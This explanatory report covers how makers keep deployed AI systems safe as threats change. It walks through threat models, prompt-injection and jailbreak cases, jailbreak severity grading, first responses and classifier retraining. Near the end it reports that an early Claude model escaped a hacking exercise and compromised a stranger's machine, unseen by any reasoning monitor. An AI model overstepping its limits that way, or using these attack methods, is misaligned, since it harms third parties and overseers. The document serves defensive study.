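# Updating deployed AI systems after the threats to them change

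## What a deployed AI system is made of and how the threats to it change

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model and everything it runs with in use: its maker's instructions, the tools it can operate, its permissions, the monitoring of its traffic, its safeguards (any measures against misuse or attack) and, in a vehicle or weapon, the hardware that carries it. Its makers build and test it against the threats they expect. After release, those expectations become outdated as attackers find new methods, people with other aims start using the system, and the system itself gains abilities. Companies that host assistants on their own servers can respond with a change that reaches every user at once, but makers of vehicles and military equipment have to get the change into machines in the field.

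### The parts of a deployed system

An update need not mean a new model. Seven parts of a deployed system can change separately:

- Model weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a change of this kind: the company trained a new model against freshly discovered attacks and put it behind the agent in its web browser.
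- System instructions, the standing text a model receives before anything the user types. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began a pilot of a browsing assistant in August 2025, it revised this text to tell Claude how to handle sensitive data.
- Classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that read requests or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, introduces one that compares each action the assistant is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks a mismatch.
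- Tools and permissions, meaning what the system can operate and what it may do without asking. In Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, the agent has to stop for confirmation before a high-impact action even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow".
- Access rules, which settle who may use the system and where it may go. During the pilot Anthropic shut its browsing assistant out of financial sites, adult content and pirated content.
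- Monitoring. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that condenses single interactions into summaries and then examines the summaries account by account, because an automated influence operation may look harmless one message at a time.
- Onboard hardware, such as cameras and other sensors. As the committee behind the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) pointed out to the US Air Force, even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data that reaches the model.

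Changes outside the weights can substantially reduce successful attacks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, the mitigations in the August pilot, including site permissions and confirmation prompts, cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

The parts of a deployed AI system can be changed separately, but a change to one can affect the others. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes a deployed system as a model plus the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it, which may be a cloud service, a portable device or a weapon. After administrators repair the infrastructure, engineers have to test the model again in case the repair has disrupted how it works. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the exact set of versions running together at the time.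 If someone rewrites the instructions or swaps a classifier, the new configuration is, strictly speaking, untested.

### Threat models

A threat model is a written account of who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what they know. The system's makers use it to decide which tests to run and which safeguards are worth adding.

Most threat models for AI assistants deal with one of two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help it should have refused. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks. In prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that an AI agent reads, hoping to divert the agent from the user's purpose. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarize unread mail, and one of the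 emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The agent has to read that email to write the summary.

Three defence papers from 2026 supply most of what a short threat model for a browsing assistant needs. In *SPIDES* (2026) the assistant works inside the user's logged-in sessions. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) the attacker is a third party and never the user. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) adds a list of things a web attacker cannot do. Put together, with a last line on the attacker's knowledge, they come to something like this:

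> The assistant reads pages, clicks, types and navigates in the user's own accounts. The attacker is an outsider who wants the assistant to abandon the user's task and do something else, such as forwarding private mail, sending money or deleting files. The attacker can write anything on a web page they control and can send the user an email or a shared document. They cannot run programs on the user's computer, see the model's weights or alter the assistant's protected storage. They know the published techniques and can try again after a failure.

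Papers disagree about how much power to assume an attacker has. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* objects to earlier work in which the attacker can alter the agent's surroundings at will, because this overstates what real attackers can do. *SPIDES* assumes that once untrusted content has reached the model, the attacker simply chooses the model's response. Assuming a weaker attacker leaves the assistant more freedom to be useful, but it relies on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and these go out of date. The *SPIDES* assumption does not depend on how clever the next attack technique is. However, it requires designers to restrict what the assistant does after reading any web page, which is awkward because a single click may follow a link or delete an account.

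Stricter safeguards also tend to produce more false positives. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Anthropic notes that its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of text) while limiting enforcement against benign content. At that volume, even a tiny error rate affects many people, so a maker who tightens a safeguard against a new threat has to consider the effect on everyone else.

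### Four ways a threat model goes out of date

New attack techniques are the most familiar reason that threats change. In December 2025 OpenAI updated its browser agent after internal red teaming, in which a system's owner has it attacked to find its weaknesses, uncovered a new class of prompt injections. The red teamer was a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It could test each attack on a simulation of the target before committing to it. In one successful attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Only one part of the threat model above had changed, which was what attackers know.

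This sort of change weakens some safeguards more than others. A classifier that looks for suspicious wording has to recognise the new trick. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, and it also applies fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses the agent can open or pass information to. These rules work the same whether or not a detector recognises the attack. They are more likely to fail when somebody gives the agent a new way to send information out that the rules do not cover.

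Threats can also change when different people start using the same techniques. In 2025 Anthropic published an account of what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign (cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A maker who had planned for spammers and bored teenagers would have to reconsider its defences against spies. A blocked spammer can move to an easier service, but a spy who wants a particular organisation's files has reason to keep trying, spread the work over many accounts and make each request look ordinary. This behaviour may never trigger limits and alarms tuned to spammers.

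The makers cause some of these changes when they give the system new abilities or connect it to more things. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. It responded with new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. The same model without the tool would have needed neither. This is the only kind of change that the maker schedules, so the maker should be prepared for it.

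The last kind of change happens outside the system, when attackers gain other tools. Makers often judge a dangerous ability by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the system than without it. Uplift falls when other tools let people do the same things. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) highlights the 2026 safety report's finding that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Suppose a hosted assistant refuses to write scam emails in Finnish. The refusal hinders scammers as long as no freely available model writes decent Finnish. Once one does, the refusal protects hardly anybody but still blocks a teacher who wants samples for a class on fraud. Attackers can also use the new model to keep generating hidden instructions to try on browsing assistants, so its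 release can weaken the case for the refusal while strengthening the case for defenses against hidden instructions.

### Drift, and people who react

Systems also go out of date because of drift, which is change in the world that is not a reaction to the system. The National Academies committee gives examples from military sensing, where landscapes in satellite images alter slowly, dirt builds up on a sensor, or a model trained without data from freezing weather is used in winter for the first time. Adversarial change comes from people reacting to the system, such as an opponent who has worked out what the model looks for and paints or covers a vehicle accordingly.

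Drift and deliberate attack can look alike from inside the system, since a dirty lens and good camouflage can both cause it to miss vehicles. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insist on separating failures without an attacker from deliberate manipulation, because otherwise nobody can say what caused a given failure. Engineers correct for drift by collecting fresh data and retraining, and the repair lasts if the world changes slowly. Against an adversary, fresh data show the method used last time, which the adversary may since have changed. The National Academies committee adds that an adversary who controls part of the environment can plant misleading examples in the data engineers gather for retraining.

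How long a test stays useful depends on whether the change in conditions is a response to the system. Snow falls whether or not a model recognises trucks, so a test on a fair sample of snowy images gives a decent estimate of next week's performance. An adaptive adversary observes the defence and changes method in response, dropping whatever the safeguard blocks and keeping whatever gets through. The safeguard's success against last month's attacks is therefore part of the reason new attacks differ from them.

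Anthropic's published results for its browsing assistant give some idea of the size of the effect. In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic tested the same model in a newer evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Those attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the model alone and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards of November 2025.

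The twelvefold difference between 1.4% and 16.7% is not a reliable measure of the decline, because the set-ups differ. The November runs had the model's extended reasoning switched off, and Anthropic has since replaced the software that graded the results. Comparisons within each test are more reliable. The November safeguards reduced successful attacks by more than four fifths in the evaluation done at the time, and by about a twentieth in the later one. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product, though it has no obvious motive to exaggerate this finding.

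The newer models did far better in the later evaluation. With current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had by then retired its original test because none of its attacks worked against the new models. These results fit the finding in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that success rates for prompt injection have been falling. But a success rate depends on which attacks are tried and how many attempts the attacker gets. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. The zero for Opus 5 may hold up better than the earlier 1.4% did, because the newest classifier checks what the assistant is about to do and does not have to recognise the wording of an attack. That is a guess about attackers, however, and Anthropic calls prompt injection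 "a moving target".

### The order of the work

Updating a deployed AI system after a threat changes takes seven steps: notice, grade, contain, fix, re-test, release and record. Someone first has to notice the change, through monitoring, red teaming or an outside report. They grade it by how much harm it could do and how many people could repeat it. To contain it, they limit the harm with quick measures, such as switching off a tool for some accounts or, at the extreme, withdrawing a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The fix takes longer. OpenAI trains new versions of its agent on the attacks that beat the current one, and uses traces of those attacks to improve monitoring and instructions. Re-testing has to check that the fix stops the new attack and has not caused a regression, a failure in something that used to work. The makers then release the update, preferably to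 a few users first and with a way back to the previous version. Last, they record which configuration is running where and which tests it has passed, so that whoever notices the next change knows which system they are examining.

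## Noticing a new threat, grading it and choosing the first response

Developers learn of new threats by watching their own traffic, paying outsiders for reports, hiring firms to follow criminal forums, attacking their own systems and, occasionally, hearing from a government or a competitor. Each of these methods misses some threats. Nearly all of them are aimed at finding attackers, so they are slow to catch a system that does harm without one.

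### How developers find out

Usage monitoring shows what people really try, which testers can't fully predict. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the measures that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, describes two layers of monitoring. Real-time classifiers run while the user waits, so they have to be fast and use little computing power. Offline classifiers analyze the traffic afterwards and can use more. If they flag a conversation that passed the real-time classifiers, it may contain a new jailbreak, and counting such conversations gives a rough estimate of how often people find one.

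Monitoring also depends on knowing which behaviour is a bad sign, and that knowledge goes out of date. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers in this group used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, since the model could supply whatever the user lacked. The number of techniques, which security analysts used to rely on partly to judge an attacker, was therefore a poor guide. Whether someone worked through a chat window or a programming tool made no difference either. The stage of the attack was a better guide. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, but only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which is harder. The share of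 actors that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Those figures describe people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to assess, and may leave out more careful attackers. Monitoring also covers only the developer's own service, so an attacker who switches to an open-weight model no longer appears in the data.

Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, attract people who can break a system but don't want to misuse it. In May 2025 Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak. It estimated that a good one takes a skilled person about 50 hours, which puts the top reward at $520 an hour. The company also planned to run its monitoring on the bounty hunters' traffic, which would test whether the monitors detect people it knows are trying to break in.

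Researchers who refuse a bounty programme's terms won't report jailbreaks through it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that the CBRN bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where users can flag a bad answer but can't explain the method that produced it, which engineers need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks for a living and would gain from better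 terms, but they quote the contracts, and the wording is as restrictive as they claim.

Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 addresses some of this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies, but the programme doesn't pay for submissions.

Anthropic hires threat intelligence firms to monitor places where attackers talk to each other. The firms watch for universal CBRN jailbreaks in circulation, black markets that sell them, and leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Keys from organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers matter most, because a thief can use them without a jailbreak. The firms can find a technique only after someone shares it or offers it for sale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko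 Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which it could do without posting anything on a public forum.

Red teaming can find an attack before anyone uses it, within the limits of the testers' time and methods. Anthropic once invited the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system guarded by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and each spent at least 33 hours on it. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Anthropic's defensive method had by January 2026 survived 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. That result covered only the attack methods that existed at the time. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a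 stronger automated attack that needs to see only whether a prompt gets through. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1,700 hours because the two companies' defences differ.

Figures from outside testers need similar care. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker making 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the tracker did find these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety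 Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave runs, uses a more practical measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

Governments and competitors sometimes have information that a developer would not get any other way, but their reports can be second-hand and lack detail. When officials acted on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". Engineers can't reproduce a jailbreak from a description of its effects, and two weeks later the two sides still disagreed about how serious this one was. CNAS wants the US government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to run a permanent intake desk that would reproduce each reported attack and try it on other companies' models.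 Competitors can already share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that brokered an agreement among its members to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this channel.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Reports arrive faster than engineers can act on them, and they vary enormously. One jailbreak gets a model to explain something any textbook covers, and another gets it to write working attacks on request. In summer 2026, as it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, meant to let companies and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. It grades each one on four axes:

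- Capability gain is the uplift from a single successful use, measured against the tools attackers already have. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that only helps novices. A technique that yields many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
- Breadth is how many different tasks, targets or types of attack the technique works on. If it works on one vulnerability (a flaw in a piece of software) and nothing else, it scores zero.
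- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public prompt gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 ("Informational"). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional severity level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

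A grader can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough, when no fix will be ready soon, or when the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at either end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 if it comes straight from common tutorials.

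A jailbreak that a researcher keeps quiet about scores lower on the discoverability axis than the same jailbreak after a leak, so a confidentiality agreement lowers the grade of any jailbreak it covers. This makes sense as a measure of current danger. But the grade can jump overnight with no change to the model, and if a developer put off a fix because the grade was low, that fix may then be overdue.

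### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of programs used. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text.

Anthropic describes three versions of a case in which someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in all three. The first two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0. In that version the grader never reaches the other three axes, so it doesn't matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is.

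The 2021 case also shows why the floor rule exists. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth and might have a fairly low total, yet it would have given whoever had it a way into servers all over the world. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, covers this case almost exactly.

Grades on this scale go out of date, just as threat models do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that a capability that is advanced today may be common defensive practice later. Anthropic applies the same idea to Fable 5, whose classifiers aim to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but let it find the rest so that defenders can repair them. The grade of an old jailbreak can therefore fall when a competitor releases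 a better model.

Demonstrations also become harder to interpret. A careful researcher will naturally test a jailbreak on an old, harmless flaw. That demonstration alone scores zero, even if the same technique would let the model find unknown flaws. To learn how much capability the jailbreak adds, someone has to test the jailbroken model on something new, which takes more work and carries more risk.

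A moving baseline can also hide a growing problem. In its 2025 report on CBRN safeguards, Anthropic measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. If five companies' models all come to offer the same dangerous help, that help counts against every model under a 2023 baseline but against none under the CJS baseline, because attackers could get it from the other four. The moving baseline is the right one for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one model achieves little while four others offer the same help. However, it is a poor way to judge whether attackers are better off than they were before any of these models existed.

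### Criticism, and what came next

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from a newsletter for security professionals, warns that such scores can be misused, as CVSS scores have been. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from outside, but organisations used it to set repair deadlines until the US cybersecurity agency stopped using it to set federal ones.

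The Resilient Cyber newsletter finds a similar gap in the CJS scale, which ignores where the model is running. A jailbreak gets the same grade in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that can change a company's live systems. This matters more to the company running the agent than to the model's developer, who has to fix the jailbreak for every customer and can reasonably plan for the deployment where it would do the most harm. The company has to adjust the grade for its own circumstances, and the newsletter's author expects that most companies won't, because most never did with CVSS. The author, who discloses being a founding member of a competing project, would like an independent standards body to own the scale.

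Other critics also worry about who owns the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the draft as a bid to set rules for the whole industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading their own products, because confirming a universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that has boasted of surviving red teaming. They propose allowing appeals to an independent expert and publishing figures on how often a company overrules that expert.

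The floor rule gives some protection here because a developer can't lower a computed score. But the developer can still be lenient when it scores the axes, and a zero for capability gain decides the grade regardless of the other scores. Anthropic published this rule about zeros while it was arguing that weaker models could do everything the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak had unlocked. Log4Shell shows that the rule is defensible on its merits, but capability gain is the score that most needs an outside check.

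Other scales include different factors. CNAS had proposed four axes a few days earlier. One of them, depth, has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft and records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. 0DIN runs a bug bounty, and the scoring system in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to how many companies' models a technique affects.

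In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of an industry-wide Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum but that nobody has confirmed a link. The axes are nearly the same under new names (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery), and each is scored from 0 to 3. The baseline moves in this framework too. The top score for capability gain is easier to test, because it means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. The top score for scope requires the technique to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless, and leaves it to a platform's ordinary policies.

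The four factors still don't account for where the model is running. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on a range of jailbreaks and has invited comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, so developers had two similar drafts but no settled standard at the end of the year.

### First responses compared

Anthropic says that it can often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but that an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need weeks or months of work on new defences. The first response has to work until the fix is ready. Anthropic chooses that response based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how universal it is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, how much work the response would take to build, and how the response would affect legitimate users.

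Six responses are available almost immediately. The time for classifiers comes from a developer's published plan, and the other times are estimates based on what each change involves.

| First response | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Easy: restore the old text | Low: some overcautious answers |
| Widen a classifier's safety margin | Often 1–10 days | Easy: narrow it again | High in the affected field: many more false positives |
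| Send requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing exists | Easy: turn the routing off | Moderate: a weaker answer in place of a refusal |
| Cut tools or permissions | Minutes, if a switch exists | Easy, though interrupted work may need repair | High for people who rely on the tool, none for others |
| Restrict accounts | Minutes each, after an investigation | Partial: a wrongly banned user has already lost time | None for most, severe for the wrongly banned |
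| Withdraw the system | Hours | Slow: return may need a fix and official consent | Total, for everyone |

Changing the instructions is the lightest measure. When a classifier flags a user as possibly trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add text to Claude's instructions for that conversation. This works only if the model follows the added text, and many jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its instructions. Changing the instructions is therefore adequate for a low-grade problem or as a stopgap for a few hours.

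A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block. A wider margin catches more attacks whose purpose is only partly disguised, even before the developer understands the new trick, but the people it affects are mostly innocent. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it concedes that this blocks a large fraction of requests in a category it does not consider very worrying, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Much of that category is routine work for the defenders a cyber safeguard is supposed to help.

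Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, known as a fallback, reduces the harm from false positives. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, a classifier wrongly flagged the request and the system passed the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8. This was annoying, but the writer still had a model to work with. A fallback follows the same logic as capability gain, so it suits dangers that only the strongest models pose. It doesn't help against scam emails, which a weak model can also write well.

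Removing an agent's tools works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, since an agent that can't send email can't forward anyone's tax documents. Restricting accounts is precise if the developer knows whom to restrict, but the study of 832 banned accounts suggests that this has become harder to judge, and a determined attacker can try to open another account. CNAS mentions the broader option of limiting the system to people with verified identities, which keeps out casual misusers but also everyone who can't or won't show identification.

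Withdrawing the system comes last on CNAS's list of responses, after patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally and checking identities. Only withdrawal stops every use of a jailbreak that nobody yet understands, but it also takes the system away from every customer at once. Restoring access can be slow, as with Fable 5, which was unavailable for about three weeks.

The four CJS axes help with this choice if developers read them in pairs. Ease of weaponization and discoverability indicate how soon a jailbreak will cause trouble, so high scores on them favour the fastest measure. Capability gain and breadth indicate how bad the trouble could be, and so how much inconvenience to legitimate users is worth accepting. A public prompt that unlocks little of value calls for something quick and simple, such as new instructions, while a very harmful technique known only to one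 discreet researcher leaves time to build a narrow fix that avoids disrupting other users. When the facts are in dispute, as they often are in the first days, a measure that is easy to undo is also better because the developer may turn out to be wrong.

### When the threat is the system's own conduct

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that involved no attacker. OpenAI had given limited internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks by itself. During that use, the company saw kinds of failure that its existing pre-release tests had not caught, and it paused access.

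OpenAI's explanation is that the persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Tests built for short tasks would rarely reveal this problem. If, for example, each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an unwanted action, about 1% of ten-step tasks would go wrong, compared with about 63% of thousand-step tasks.

During the pause, OpenAI made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to behave better over long tasks. It added monitoring of each run's full sequence of actions, or trajectory. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. Then it restored access, again to a limited group.

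Pausing is near the severe end of the six responses, but it caused fairly little disruption here because only a few people inside the company were already using the model. If the same failures had appeared after a public release, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving a misbehaving model in service and cutting off its customers. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the means to intervene, pause or go back to an earlier version. It presents the episode as support for its policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from use. A less flattering reading is that the tests missed the failures, which came to light only when staff used the model.

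OpenAI noticed its problem while the model was in use, but Anthropic disclosed only in September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real organisation during a hacking exercise in January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* recounts how it happened. The model had accidentally broken its practice target and tried eight times to quit the task. It then discovered that the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, found a stranger's machine, used a password it came across there to gain administrator access, and collected more credentials. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated party, so a monitor that searched its reasoning for bad intentions would have found very little. Simply checking the machines it contacted against a list of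 those in the exercise would probably have caught the attack the same day.

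## Retraining a safeguard or a model against a new attack

A quick measure such as a wider safety margin or a disabled tool gives engineers time to prepare a proper fix. The fix is usually to train the model further, or to train a classifier further without changing the model. Training takes thousands of examples, but a developer who has just learned of an attack may have only one. Developers therefore generate most of the examples with language models, starting from written rules, the known attack, or new attacks that another model has discovered.

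### Updating a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. To update a classifier, staff change the rules and run the training process again. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a process that comes down to six steps:

1. Revise the rules. Someone adds a category for the new threat or redraws an existing one. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without a harmless list, a classifier tends to block too much.
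2. Generate examples. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists. Another model removes any refusals that crept in.
3. Vary the examples. Software translates them, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes all at once. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
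4. Retrain. Engineers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on these examples, and add harmless requests from contractors so that it also learns what ordinary questions look like.
5. Set the threshold, which is the score at which the classifier blocks. Engineers try many settings and keep the one that catches the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit in the 2025 work was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to refusals in harmless multi-turn conversations.
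6. Check both kinds of error. Engineers look for misses using jailbreaks built from techniques that they kept out of the training data, and for false positives using a sample of real conversations.

Engineers have to check for both missed attacks and false positives because it is easy to eliminate either one by increasing the other. A classifier that blocks everything misses no attacks, but it also blocks every harmless request. Anthropic's prototype erred heavily towards blocking too much.

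### The first Constitutional Classifiers

To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Partial success is of limited use to an attacker who needs a whole procedure. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten steps would get detailed answers to all of them about 0.6% of the time.

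However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for a public product.

One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until engineers found a fault in the software around the classifier. Retraining would not have fixed the fault, which let the software send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

Anthropic then expanded the harmless rules, reset the thresholds and trained a smaller classifier, which needed less computing, on more varied examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in February 2025, reports that the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The computing required rose by 23.7%.

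The human and automated results came from different systems. People had attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, while the usable version had faced only generated prompts. The public challenge that month then gave human attackers a week with a demonstration system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end, and one participant had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged to give people a fixed target. In normal service, it says, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and updated the classifiers if it found a weakness. The challenge therefore measured how long one version lasted against a few hundred motivated people, and did not test the updating.

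### The next generation

The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and neither checked the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or could have the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only to someone who had read the request, so more training could not have taught the output classifier to recognise them without the input.

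Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack could get past the classifiers while preserving more of the model's ability.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the model's answer together as the model writes. It roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, engineers put a cheaper classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. The cheaper classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so its false positives waste some computing power but don't block any answers.

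The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it writes. Because the model already produces these activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

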